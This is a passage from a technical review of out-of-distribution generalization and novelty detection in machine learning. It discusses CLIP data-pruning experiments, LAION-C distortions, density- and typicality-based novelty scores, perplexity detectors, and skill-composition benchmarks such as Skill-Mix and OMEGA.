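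They also tested a more realistic proportion of duplicates. About 40% of the closest 0.1% of matches to an MBPP exercise were duplicates, or 4 in every 10,000 training items. When they mixed duplicates of each MuSR puzzle into ordinary training data at that rate, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on unseen puzzles than models trained on clean data. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the clean model got worse during training. The rate also came from Python exercises, which are very common, whereas the team found no natural duplicates of MuSR. The experiment shows what could happen to a benchmark as well covered as MBPP, but it doesn't measure how much of any existing score is due to resemblance.

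### Removing near neighbours from CLIP's training data

The most direct way to test whether a model needs similar examples is to remove them from the training data and retrain it. An early experiment of this kind studied CLIP, which classifies a picture by choosing the class description that fits it best. CLIP did surprisingly well on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of 50,889 drawings of the kinds of things in ImageNet's photographs. Researchers considered these drawings OOD because classifiers trained on ImageNet had seen mostly photographs. But an open version of CLIP was trained on LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned images from the web, where drawings are common.

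Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, first measured the overlap. They embedded all the images with a version of CLIP and gave each test image $t_i$ its similarity to the nearest image in a training set $D$:

$$s_i(D) = \max_{x \in D} s(t_i, x)$$

LAION-400M contained near-duplicates of 1,553 of the sketches (3.1%), compared with only 18 (0.04%) in ImageNet's training set. CLIP's accuracy also rose with similarity, from 35% on sketches whose nearest neighbour had a similarity of about 0.38 to as much as 69% on sketches with a near-copy in LAION-400M.

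This correlation doesn't prove that the neighbours caused the success. A clear drawing of a common object is likely to have close neighbours and would be easy to classify anyway. The similarity scores also came from a CLIP model, which may place an image near others of its kind precisely when it represents that image well.

To test whether similar training images caused CLIP's performance on sketches, the team removed those images and retrained CLIP from scratch. They started with about 200 million LAION images, already thinned of near-copies, and added ImageNet's training photographs. For each sketch, they found the most similar ImageNet photograph and deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch than that photograph. The remaining data was no closer to the sketches than ImageNet was, but it was still more than a hundred times larger than ImageNet.

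They did the same for ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions, and for four other test sets. The table shows the accuracy of the retrained models.

| Neighbours removed | Images deleted | Sketches | Renditions (ImageNet-R) | Ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50.21% | 72.90% | 68.66% |
| Of the sketches | 8,342,783 | 44.78% | 69.35% | 68.34% |
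| Of the renditions | 5,735,749 | 46.92% | 69.48% | 68.71% |
| Of all six test sets | 12,352,759 | 44.12% | 67.88% | 68.05% |

Removing the training images most similar to the sketches lowered CLIP's accuracy on the sketches by 5.4 points. The trend among models trained only on ImageNet suggests that one with the same accuracy on photographs would classify about 14% of the sketches correctly, so CLIP kept most of its advantage. The team concluded that highly similar images contributed to CLIP's performance but could not explain most of it.

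If a test image was a sketch of a dog, they removed similar sketches of dogs from the training data but kept sketches of other animals and objects. So they did not claim that the test sketches were now OOD for CLIP.

### Removing a whole style

Several of the same researchers later removed every drawing and painting they could find (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*). They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, renditions or ambiguous, then used the labels to train classifiers to sort the rest. Images counted as natural if they kept fine texture, as photographs do, and as renditions if their textures were flat or simplified.

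The earlier experiment had barely changed the mix of styles. Renditions made up at least 7.9% of the 200 million images before pruning, and at least 6.4% of the images left after the team removed the neighbours of all six test sets.

The researchers then assembled 57 million images that their classifier confidently labelled natural and trained CLIP on those alone. For comparison, they trained it on a version of this dataset with 13 million natural images replaced by renditions, and on a random sample of the LAION data. They also removed images of the wrong style from the test sets.

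| 57 million training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.72% | 17.81% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 38.97% | 40.78% |
| Random sample | 36.99% | 39.58% |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on natural images hardly changed. The natural-only set also lacks the many ambiguous images in a random sample, but the middle row shows that adding renditions alone restored the accuracy. The relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so the researchers expect it to persist at larger scales.

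The follow-up describes this as a direct challenge to the 2023 paper, though the two sets of results are compatible. CLIP can classify a sketch of a dog without having seen a very similar one, if it has seen plenty of other sketches. The 2023 conclusion that CLIP learns generalizable features remains plausible, but the experiment did not show that those features extend to a style missing from training. Nearest-neighbour similarity did not reveal this limitation, because a training image can share a test image's style without being very similar to it overall.

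The follow-up also states that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization", which goes further than its results support. The test sets have hundreds of classes, so 17.81% accuracy is far above guessing. Some of that accuracy may come from renditions left in the training data by mistake, since the classifier's threshold allowed about one image in fifty to be mislabelled. But models trained on more natural images also needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy, so some of what they learned from photographs carried over to renditions.

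### Making images that the web lacks

Removing data requires training a model again, which is impractical for the largest ones. The alternative is to create inputs that the web is unlikely to contain. The blur and noise that Hendrycks and Dietterich added to ImageNet photographs no longer qualify, since web images are often blurred or noisy. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, designed six stranger distortions:

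- rebuilding the picture as a mosaic of other pictures
- shifting strips of it sideways, with false colours, like a digital glitch
- redrawing it as bent vertical lines
- covering it with geometric shapes
- covering it with stickers cut from other images
- brightening and darkening it in a checkerboard pattern

They applied each at five strengths to photographs from 16 broad classes, such as birds, boats and chairs, and tested 58 models.

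Li and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that the results are more OOD, relative to LAION, than the older corruptions. One is that they easily found LAION images resembling the older corruptions. They also compared features computed by a CLIP model, using the Fréchet inception distance. If two collections of images have average features $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and covariances $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$, the distance is

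$$\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

The measured distance between LAION and LAION-C was about 70, compared with about 40 for the older corruptions. This suggests that the new distortions change images more, but it doesn't show that they are absent from the web. The formula compares whole collections, so a folder of only lighthouse pictures would also be far from LAION, even if LAION had thousands of them.

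Their remaining evidence is that models do worse on LAION-C. They reason that if models solve one test almost perfectly and struggle with another, the harder one is probably more OOD. But they chose distortions that challenged models in early trials, and set the maximum strength so that either people or a standard vision model did no better than guessing. Much of the difficulty was therefore deliberate. Covering every photograph with an opaque grey rectangle would make the test even harder without making it a better test of unfamiliarity. Their reasoning also implies that LAION-C would become less OOD whenever someone built a better model, even one trained on the same data.

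Another of their experiments gives better evidence. They fine-tuned a large model on about 336,000 training images with the same six distortions. Its average accuracy across them rose from 57% to 88%, and its accuracy on stickers, the hardest, rose from 25% to 67%. Fine-tuning could not have helped this much if the distortions had simply destroyed the information in the images. It closed about 30 points of the 43-point gap between the model's original average and perfect accuracy. This is a rough estimate of how much accuracy the model had lost because the distortions were unfamiliar. It may be too high, because the researchers suspect that the fine-tuned model relied on cues that people would not use.

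The loss of accuracy also varied widely. The same model classified 88% of the checkerboard images correctly before any training on them. In a laboratory, 19 people saw each distorted image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose a class. The best models roughly matched the best person on mosaics, glitches and vertical lines, although people did better at the strongest level of vertical lines. On stickers, shapes and checkerboards, the best models did far better. Even if none of these distortions occurs on the web, that fact alone would not have predicted which ones a model would handle poorly without training.

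## Novelty scores and the question they answer

Most people who use a model can't retrain it or search its training data. They have the input, the model's response and perhaps its internal numbers, so novelty scores have to be computed from those.

### How detectors compute a score

A classifier first gives each class $k$ a raw number $z_k$, called a logit, then turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

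$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The simplest score is the top probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel used. Variants use the largest logit or the entropy of the probabilities, which is highest when all the probabilities are equal.

The Mahalanobis distance uses features, the numbers that the network computes just before the logits. The developer runs the training images through the network and records the average features $\mu_c$ of each class $c$, along with the covariance $\Sigma$, which describes how features vary within classes. For an input $x$ with features $e(x)$, the squared distance to the nearest class is

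$$\min_c \; (e(x)-\mu_c)^\top \, \Sigma^{-1} \, (e(x)-\mu_c)$$

Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10. A deviation of 5 adds 25 to the score if it is in the first feature, but only 0.25 if it is in the second. This scaling can greatly affect results. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) separated toxic texts from safe ones by their distance from the centre of the safe ones. The AUROC was 0.733 with ordinary distance and 0.944 with Mahalanobis distance.

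An ensemble is a set of models trained separately on the same data, and its novelty score is how much they disagree. If $p_1, \dots, p_M$ are the models' probabilities, $\bar{p}$ is their average and $H$ is entropy, then

$$\text{disagreement} = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

If one model is 99% sure that a picture shows a cat and another is 99% sure that it shows a dog, their average is 50–50, with an entropy of 1 bit. Each model alone has an entropy of 0.08 bits, so the disagreement is 0.92 bits. If both models had answered 50–50, the disagreement would be zero. Researchers call disagreement epistemic uncertainty, because more data could settle it. The rest is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the input.

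Another score comes from generative models, which learn to produce data like their training examples. These models assign each input a likelihood, and a low likelihood suggests novelty. The version for text is perplexity, which averages over tokens so that a text does not look novel merely because it is long.

### Unusual features and uncertain labels

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that none of these scores measures whether an input came from a different distribution. Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual the network's features are, and softmax confidence measures how strongly the network favors one class over the others. An input from a different distribution can have typical features and get a confident prediction.

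Training teaches a classifier features that separate its own classes and does little to teach it others. The researchers trained a small network to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish dogs from cats, so the features of the two overlapped almost entirely. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

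Even when a network has learned features useful for detecting OOD inputs, the detector may not be able to identify them. For four networks trained on ImageNet, the researchers searched for the few feature directions that best separated ImageNet from a collection of new images. Using only those directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But directions chosen for one collection made it harder to detect others. Choosing them well requires examples of the OOD inputs, which a developer usually lacks.

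Uncertainty about an image's label can be a misleading sign of whether the image is out-of-distribution. Some ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so their labels are ambiguous even though the photographs come from the training distribution. Uncertainty scores separated these photographs from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Conversely, a network trained on cars and trucks confidently labelled dogs as trucks. In tests of 14 image models on three collections of new images, a threshold on the top probability that accepted 95% of ImageNet images as familiar also accepted an average of 66.5% of the new images.

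They found the same problem in BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A threshold that accepted 95% of familiar sentence pairs also accepted about 95% of pairs based on image captions. This example is weaker because the captions came with the same task and possible answers, so BART's confidence may have been justified.

### Why more data can make an ensemble agree

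Ensembles may also have this problem. Their members should disagree wherever the data leaves the answer open, but according to the paper, enough data from one distribution can remove the disagreement without including any from another.

Suppose that the models are straight lines fitted to noisy measurements, that every $x$ lies between 0 and 1, and that the noise has a standard deviation of 1. With 100 measurements, the uncertainty in the prediction at $x = 10$ is about 3.3. With a million, it is about 0.03. All plausible lines then give nearly the same prediction at $x = 10$, even though no measurement was taken near it. If the true relationship bends after $x = 1$, those predictions will all be wrong.

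The researchers demonstrated the effect with a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks. They kept a trained network's features fixed and used a probability distribution to represent uncertainty about the final layer's weights. As the training set grew, this distribution narrowed and OOD detection got worse, until it was about as poor as a single model's.

A final layer on fixed features is like the straight line in that enough data determines its answers everywhere. Large neural networks are more flexible. Two can agree on every training example and still differ elsewhere, so an ensemble might keep disagreeing about new inputs no matter how much familiar data it is trained on. The experiment shows that disagreement can disappear while OOD inputs still exist, but not that it always will.

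### Low density and the likelihood ratio

Likelihood looks like a more direct measure, because it describes the training distribution itself. But deciding where an input came from requires a comparison. Let $p(x)$ be the density of input $x$ under the training distribution, $p(x \mid \text{OOD})$ its density under the other distribution, and $\pi$ the share of inputs in use that come from the other distribution. Bayes' rule gives

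$$p(\text{OOD} \mid x) = \frac{\pi\, r(x)}{\pi\, r(x) + (1-\pi)}, \qquad r(x) = \frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x)}$$

The probability that an input is OOD rises with the ratio $r(x)$, and a model of the training data supplies only the ratio's denominator.

The paper illustrates this with two normal distributions, both with a standard deviation of 1. Training inputs are centred on 0 and OOD inputs on 2, so the ratio is $e^{2x-2}$.

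| Input $x$ | Training density $p(x)$ | Ratio $r(x)$ |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.004 | 0.0003 |
| 0 | 0.399 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.054 | 7.4 |

A detector that flags inputs with low training density will flag −3 before 2. Yet −3 is about 3,000 times as likely under the training distribution as under the other distribution, while 2 is seven times as likely under the other. Ranking inputs by the ratio of the two densities gives an AUROC of 0.921. Ranking them by training density alone gives 0.855, even with a perfect model of the training data.

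A worse model can even be a better detector. Suppose someone wrongly models the training data as centred on −5. The density then falls steadily from left to right across nearly all inputs, so ranking by low density is almost the same as ranking by the ratio, and the AUROC rises to 0.921. The paper reports a similar effect on real images, where a model of ImageNet features became steadily better at detecting new classes as the researchers degraded it.

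The wrong model works here only because the OOD inputs lie to the right. If they were centred on −2, its AUROC would be 0.079, while the perfect model's would still be 0.855. Scoring by low density is therefore a reasonable choice for a developer who has no idea what the OOD inputs will look like. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* that scoring by likelihood alone amounts to assuming that OOD inputs are spread evenly over all possible inputs.

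### How density depends on coordinates

Density also depends on how we describe the data. Suppose a factory cuts square tiles with sides spread evenly between 0 and 1 metre. The density of side lengths is 1 throughout, so no tile looks more unusual than another. If the factory records areas instead, a tile with side $s$ has density $1/(2s)$, which is 5 for a side of 0.1 and about 0.56 for a side of 0.9. The larger tile now looks nine times as unusual as the smaller one, though the tiles are the same.

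In general, if $f$ converts one description into another without losing information, the new density is the old one divided by how much $f$ stretches the space around $x$:

$$p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = p_X(x)\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}(x)\right|^{-1}$$

The numerator and denominator of the ratio $r(x)$ change by the same factor, which cancels. If the side lengths of a second factory's tiles have density $2s$, the ratio is $2s$ whether we measure sides or areas.

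Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, used this formula to show how little density alone can tell us about an input. Under weak assumptions, a change of coordinates can make any distribution uniform, giving every input the same density. Other changes of coordinates can completely reverse the ranking of inputs by density. Treating low density as a sign of novelty therefore assumes that the chosen coordinates reflect what makes an input novel.

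This objection applies to continuous data, such as the embeddings of a text. A string of tokens has a probability rather than a density, and relabelling strings doesn't change their probabilities. But perplexity depends on how the vocabulary splits the text. A text with probability $20^{-20}$ has a perplexity of 20 if one vocabulary splits it into 20 tokens, and 400 if another splits it into 10.

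### Typicality

An input can also be suspicious because its likelihood is too high. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) discusses a generative model trained on CIFAR-10's pictures of animals and vehicles. The model assigned higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to its training images, yet it never produced anything like a house number.

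A biased coin shows how this is possible. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, which is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads. But there are about $10^{28}$ sequences with 60 heads, so people usually get about 60 heads and practically never get 100.

Information theorists describe the results that people actually see as the typical set. It contains the sequences whose average surprise per item is within some small $\varepsilon$ of the distribution's entropy $H$:

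$$\left| -\frac{1}{N}\log p(x_1, \dots, x_N) - H \right| \le \varepsilon$$

A sequence of all heads falls outside this set because it is too predictable. A typicality test could flag the prompt that repeats one word 1,700 times for the same reason, but a detector that flags high perplexity would probably miss it.

Nalisnick and colleagues turned the definition into a test that detected several datasets that likelihood alone had missed. Its success on the same pair of datasets varied drastically between types of generative model. The test also cannot reliably detect a distribution whose typical set lies inside the model's typical set.

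*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* objects that typicality, like density, depends on what one measures. In a 100-dimensional normal distribution centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1 in each dimension, nearly all samples lie about 10 units from the centre. The point whose coordinates all equal 1 is exactly 10 units away, so it looks typical. But its coordinates average 1, while the average for a real sample is usually within 0.2 of zero, so the point is very unusual by that measure. Le Lan and Dinh add that every input passes the typicality test in coordinates that make the distribution uniform.

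Novelty scores also depend on the level of detail a model tracks. Suppose that half the training photographs show 1,000 breeds of dog in equal numbers and the other half show 10 breeds of cat in equal numbers. Each dog breed is then a hundred times rarer than each cat breed, so a model that tracks breeds would give every dog a higher novelty score than every cat. A developer who wants to flag horses should use a model that tracks only species. The right level of detail depends on which differences the developer cares about, and no score can determine that.

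### What broad pretraining improves

Most of the paper's argument concerns classifiers trained only on their own classes. A network pretrained on a large share of the web's images is more likely to have features that distinguish dogs from cats, whatever labels it outputs. The paper concedes that broad pretraining generally improves detection.

To measure how much room for improvement remains, the researchers trained a linear classifier to separate ImageNet images from ImageNet-OOD, a collection of images from other classes, using each network's features. A real detector would not have the OOD images to learn from, so they treated this classifier's AUROC as the best that any score based on those features could achieve. Even for the largest network, a DINOv2 model pretrained on internet-scale images, the AUROC was more than 5 points below a perfect score. They call this gap irreducible, which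 is too strong, since a more complex classifier might find differences that a linear one misses.

The scores that detectors actually use did much worse than this, though they improved with scale. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ImageNet images, a detector using the largest logit of the DINOv2 model also accepted 45% of the ImageNet-OOD images. The figure was 80% for ResNet-50, an older network trained only on ImageNet.

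The ImageNet-OOD images come from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that was used to pretrain some networks. In a comparison of 54 models, those networks detected the images much better than others with similar accuracy on ImageNet, partly because their pretraining data had included the supposedly new classes. A detector of this kind is useful for identifying pictures that don't fit a list of 1,000 labels, but its success doesn't show that a score can identify inputs that are new to the pretrained network.

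### Comparing two language models

Defenders of OOD detection can point to strong results for text. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (2023) measured distances between texts in the internal representations of a pretrained language model with no further training. The method performed well on eight pairs of datasets and separated one pair with no false positives at 95% recall.

Zhang and colleagues went further and estimated the ratio itself. They divided the probability that a pretrained language model assigned to a text by the probability assigned by a copy of the model fine-tuned on the reference data. The pretrained model represents language in general, so a high ratio means the text fits general language better than it fits the reference data.

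With newsgroup posts as the reference and sentences from film reviews as the OOD texts, the pretrained model's likelihood alone had an AUROC of 0.008. It was higher for the review sentence than for the post in nearly every pair, because the posts were much longer and every additional token lowers a text's likelihood. The ratio had an AUROC of 1.000, but this comparison overstates its advantage, since averaging likelihood over tokens would also have removed much of the effect of length. On requests to a digital assistant, where the OOD texts differed in topic, the ratio scored 0.917 and likelihood alone 0.821.

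On spam text messages, likelihood alone scored 0.960, higher than the ratio's 0.866. Spammers often misspell words on purpose, so their messages do not resemble the general language that the pretrained model represents. The ratio works best when its numerator describes the OOD inputs well.

That requirement is hard to meet when measuring what is new to the pretrained model. The model's own distribution then goes in the denominator, and the numerator needs a model of some broader body of text, which nobody has. If we instead assume that all strings are equally likely, the score again depends on likelihood alone.

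### Perplexity with the Pile as the reference

*AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) tested this harder case on a small scale. It used Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million parameters trained on the Pile, and treated the Pile as the familiar data. The OOD texts were posts from 4chan and Twitter, companies' annual reports, articles about long Covid, and clinical records.

They compared perplexity with several scores based on the model's internal representations, including their own method, AP-OOD. The usual approach averages the representations of all the tokens in a text before measuring a distance, which can hide differences between texts. If familiar texts have one token at $(1, 1)$ and another at $(-1, -1)$, while unfamiliar texts have tokens at $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$, both average to $(0, 0)$. AP-OOD learns weighted averages that can tell them apart. The table shows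 the AUROCs.

| OOD texts | Perplexity | Mahalanobis distance | AP-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| Annual reports | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Long Covid | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Clinical records | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Twitter | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Perplexity was almost perfect on tweets and no better than guessing on annual reports. Its average across all five, 0.78, would be a poor guide to its performance on a sixth.

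The low figure for annual reports may reflect how the test was labeled rather than a failure of the score. Hofmann and colleagues define an OOD text as one with low probability under the distribution of familiar data, but they label the test texts by source collection. Annual reports are full of standard phrases, and the web pages in the Pile may include many similar documents. If the model predicts these reports as well as it predicts ordinary Pile text, they are probably not OOD under the stated definition. The high figure for tweets is also ambiguous. Models predict less accurately with little preceding text, so tweets may have high perplexity partly because they are short.

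Another of their experiments scored a model's output instead of its input. The model had learned to summarize BBC articles, and they treated CNN and Daily Mail articles as OOD. The perplexity of its summaries had an AUROC of 0.42, slightly worse than guessing. They mention earlier work in which a model of this kind often summarized CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted". A stock phrase is easy to predict, so a useless answer can have low perplexity. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) reports a similar mismatch, in which the version of a model with the best accuracy on OOD data had some of the worst perplexity.

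Perplexity was more competitive in translation. Hofmann and colleagues suggest this is because a source sentence allows only a few good translations, whereas an article allows many good summaries. When many answers are acceptable, a model will spread probability across many wordings even on familiar material.

### Surprisal and rare words

Perplexity carries information about the training data. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found a strong correlation between the perplexity of statements under Ai2's OLMo models and how often the statements' word sequences occur in the models' public pretraining data. But a statement can have high perplexity because it says something unusual or because it contains rare words.

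Momen and Zarrieß (2026) tried to separate these causes in *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty*. They used human novelty ratings for 15,155 metaphorical words in published texts and conversations. Readers find "attack an argument" conventional, for example, and "the arrested water shone and danced" much less so. The researchers computed each word's surprisal, the measure of unpredictability that perplexity averages over a whole text.

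A word's rarity in the training data predicted its novelty rating better than surprisal did. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly, was 0.63 for rarity. For surprisal, it depended on how long the model had trained. In Pythia-70M, the smallest model tested, it peaked at 0.62 after 268 million of the 300 billion training tokens, then fell to 0.45 by the end.

The correlation between surprisal and word rarity peaked at the same point, at 0.95, and later fell to about 0.60. So early in training, surprisal measured little more than word rarity. As the model learned to use context, surprisal became less correlated with both word rarity and the human ratings. Momen and Zarrieß followed only their smallest model through training, but among fully trained models, the larger ones also showed weaker correlations with both.

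This doesn't mean better language models are worse at registering unusual language, since the ratings may depend partly on how rare each word is. *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* (Momen, Sitter and colleagues, 2026) includes a dataset in which each of 104 words appears in both a conventional metaphor and a novel one, so word frequency cannot explain the difference between the two. On that dataset and another artificial one, surprisal from larger models matched the novelty labels better.

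A novelty detector, however, has to compare texts that contain different words. It may assign higher perplexity to a routine clinical note full of drug names than to a very strange request in everyday English.

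## New combinations of familiar skills

A request can be unusual even when all its parts are familiar. In *Skill-Mix*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) asked language models to write two sentences about sewing that contained a metaphor, a red herring and an argument of the form "if P then Q; P; therefore Q". The web has plenty of text about sewing and many examples of each device, but perhaps no passage that combines them all. A combination is called compositionally novel if its parts or skills are familiar but did not occur together in training. If models failed on such combinations, a corpus that covered every individual skill would still leave most inputs unfamiliar, because skills can be combined in so many ways.

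### Counting the combinations

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, pointed out that combinations of skills can greatly outnumber the passages in a training corpus. Suppose there are 1,000 basic skills, such as using a metaphor or adding fractions. The number of ways to choose five of them is

$$\binom{1000}{5} \approx 8.25 \times 10^{12}$$

A corpus of 15 trillion tokens, cut into passages of 100 tokens, has 150 billion passages. If each passage uses exactly five skills, the corpus can contain at most about 2% of these combinations, and fewer if any repeat.

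Smaller combinations are a different matter. The table shows how often each would appear if the same corpus spread them evenly.

| Skills combined | Possible combinations | Average appearances of each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 499,500 | 3 million |
| 3 | 166 million | 9,000 |
| 4 | 41 billion | 18 |
| 5 | 8.25 trillion | 0.02 |

The 2% limit also depends on each passage using only five skills. A passage that uses eight contains 56 different sets of five, so 150 billion such passages could in principle cover every set. The argument would then hold only for larger combinations. There are about $2.4 \times 10^{19}$ ways to choose eight skills from 1,000, and the corpus could contain fewer than one in a hundred million of them.

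Writers often combine arithmetic with prices but rarely with sonnets, so a real corpus repeats some combinations of skills many times and contains fewer distinct ones than it would if writers combined skills evenly. People who use language models have similar habits, so a large share of their requests may use combinations that occurred in training, even though most possible combinations did not.

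### Combinations missing by chance

Arora and Goyal also give a theoretical reason why a model might handle skill combinations it has never seen. They assume that each passage requires a random set of skills. They define a model's competence on a skill as the share of comprehension questions it answers correctly about passages that require that skill.

The proof extends to pairs of skills by joining passages at random in pairs. A model that makes mistakes in 2% of single passages makes them in at most 4% of joined ones. If a better model makes mistakes in 1% of single passages, its rate on joined passages is at most 2%, the same as the first model's rate on single ones. The proof's guarantees about the first model's single skills therefore also hold for the better model's pairs of skills.

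The theory assumes a scaling law in which making both the model and its training data ten times larger roughly halves the avoidable part of the model's prediction loss. If a model is competent at single skills, a model with ten times the size and data should therefore be about as competent at pairs of skills, and one with a hundred times the size and data at sets of four. The theory does not explain how a network combines skills internally.

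An unseen combination is not out-of-distribution in this theory, because the same random process produces the training and test passages and the combination has not come up yet by chance. Arora and Goyal say that their measure of competence does not capture OOD generalization. A combination can also be missing because the data systematically excludes it, for example if one skill only appears alongside one particular other skill. The theory relies on random mixing, so it gives no reason to expect a model to succeed on such a combination.

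### What the Skill-Mix test showed

Yu and colleagues chose 101 skills with Wikipedia entries or listings, mostly from logic and rhetoric, and 100 uncommon topics, such as duelling. For each prompt, they drew $k$ skills and one topic at random and asked for a text of at most $k-1$ sentences. An answer earned full marks if it used every skill properly, stayed on topic, made sense and kept to the sentence limit. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, graded all the answers, including its own, and the researchers spot-checked the grades.

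The strictest version of the test excluded common skills and gave no credit for a skill that the answer mentioned by name. The best of GPT-4's three attempts earned full marks on 95% of prompts with two skills, 48% with four, 12% with five and 8% with six. GPT-3.5-turbo, an older model, earned full marks on 40% of prompts with two skills and 4% with three.

The researchers then estimated how many of these combinations GPT-4 could have seen. In an open training corpus called RedPajama, they calculated that an average skill appears in at most 1.44% of sentences and an average topic in at most 0.22%, and that there are at most 50 billion sentences. If skills occur independently, the share of combinations of five skills and a topic that the corpus contains is at most

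$$0.0144^5 \times 0.0022 \times (5 \times 10^{10}) \approx 0.07$$

GPT-4 succeeded on 12% of the combinations. Even if those included every combination in the corpus, the rest would make up 5% of all combinations, so more than a third of its successes were new. With six skills, GPT-4 succeeded on 8% of the combinations and the corpus contains at most 0.1% of them, so nearly all of its successes were new.

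Much of this novelty comes from the topic. Without the topic's factor of 0.0022, the same figures would allow each set of five skills to occur about 31 times in the corpus, so GPT-4 may have seen all five together in a passage about something else. The estimate also depends on the size of the corpus. If GPT-4's undisclosed training data had twice as many sentences as RedPajama, the limit for five skills and a topic would rise to 14%, above GPT-4's success rate. GPT-4's 8% success rate with six skills would still exceed the limit if the corpus were fifty times larger, but it comes from at most 100 prompts, and so from at most eight successful answers.

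Yu and colleagues show that GPT-4 could apply several skills at once to a topic where it had probably never seen them together. They have weaker evidence that the combination of skills was itself new to the model.

### Combinations withheld on purpose

Researchers who generate their own training data know what it contains. Zhao and colleagues tested their view of step-by-step reasoning with letter puzzles in an environment called DataAlchemy. They trained small language models from scratch on two operations. One moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem applied two operations in a row, and the model wrote out the intermediate result before its answer.

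The model's whole solution was correct 100% of the time on pairs of operations it had practised. The researchers then trained on three of the four possible pairs and tested on the fourth, which moved the first letter to the end twice. Only 0.01% of the solutions were fully correct. The intermediate steps were right every time, but the final answers were almost always wrong.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model had copied patterns from its training data rather than learned to reason. That fits the result, but the training data hardly required reasoning. With only three pairs to learn, a model can memorize three procedures without separating the operations within them. The withheld operation also always appeared with the alphabet shift, so no example showed it applied twice in a row.

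The researchers fixed this failure by fine-tuning the model on data that included the missing pair. The model generalized quickly even when the pair made up only about 0.015% of that data. A combination that is rare on the web may therefore be much easier for a model than one that is absent.

Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, similarly withheld combinations of two operations when pretraining models with 45 million parameters. One operation replaced each symbol according to a fixed table, and the other moved the first symbol to the end. The models practised each operation followed by itself during pretraining, but they scored 0% on problems that mixed the two, and reinforcement learning did not help.

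When mixed problems made up 2.5% of the pretraining data, the models gave exactly the right answer 75% of the time. Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy by up to 10 percentage points, depending on the order of the operations and the share of mixed problems. Because the pretraining set had 67 million examples, a 2.5% share meant about 1.7 million mixed problems, so this experiment does not show that a few examples are enough.

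### OMEGA's three kinds of generalization

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, applied the same idea to mathematics. They wrote 40 problem templates in areas such as algebra, geometry and logic, from which a program could generate as many problems as they needed. The benchmark pairs training problems with test problems that differ in one of three ways:

- Exploratory problems need a familiar method on a harder case. A model might practise counting rectangles in an octagon and then face a twelve-sided figure.
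- Compositional problems combine two methods that the model practised separately.
- Transformative problems look familiar, but the practised method fails or becomes impractical, so the model needs a different idea.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open 7-billion-parameter model, with reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems in each setting. Exploratory gains were often large but uneven. Accuracy rose by 53 points on harder logic puzzles and by 8 points on harder geometry problems.

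In the compositional tests, the model's accuracy on the separate skills was often above 69%, but its accuracy on problems that combined them typically rose by about 6 points or not at all. Two pairs of skills showed larger gains, of 7.5 and 15 points. When the researchers swapped in related skills, the gains shrank or disappeared. On transformative problems, accuracy usually stayed near zero, and on one type, training lowered it from 70% to 40%.

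One compositional test shows how much OMEGA asks for. The model practised finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and, separately, finding the roots of polynomials. It then had to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials:

$$x^5 + x^3 - x^2 - 1 = (x^3 - 1)(x^2 + 1)$$
$$x^4 - 3x^2 - 4 = (x^2 - 4)(x^2 + 1)$$

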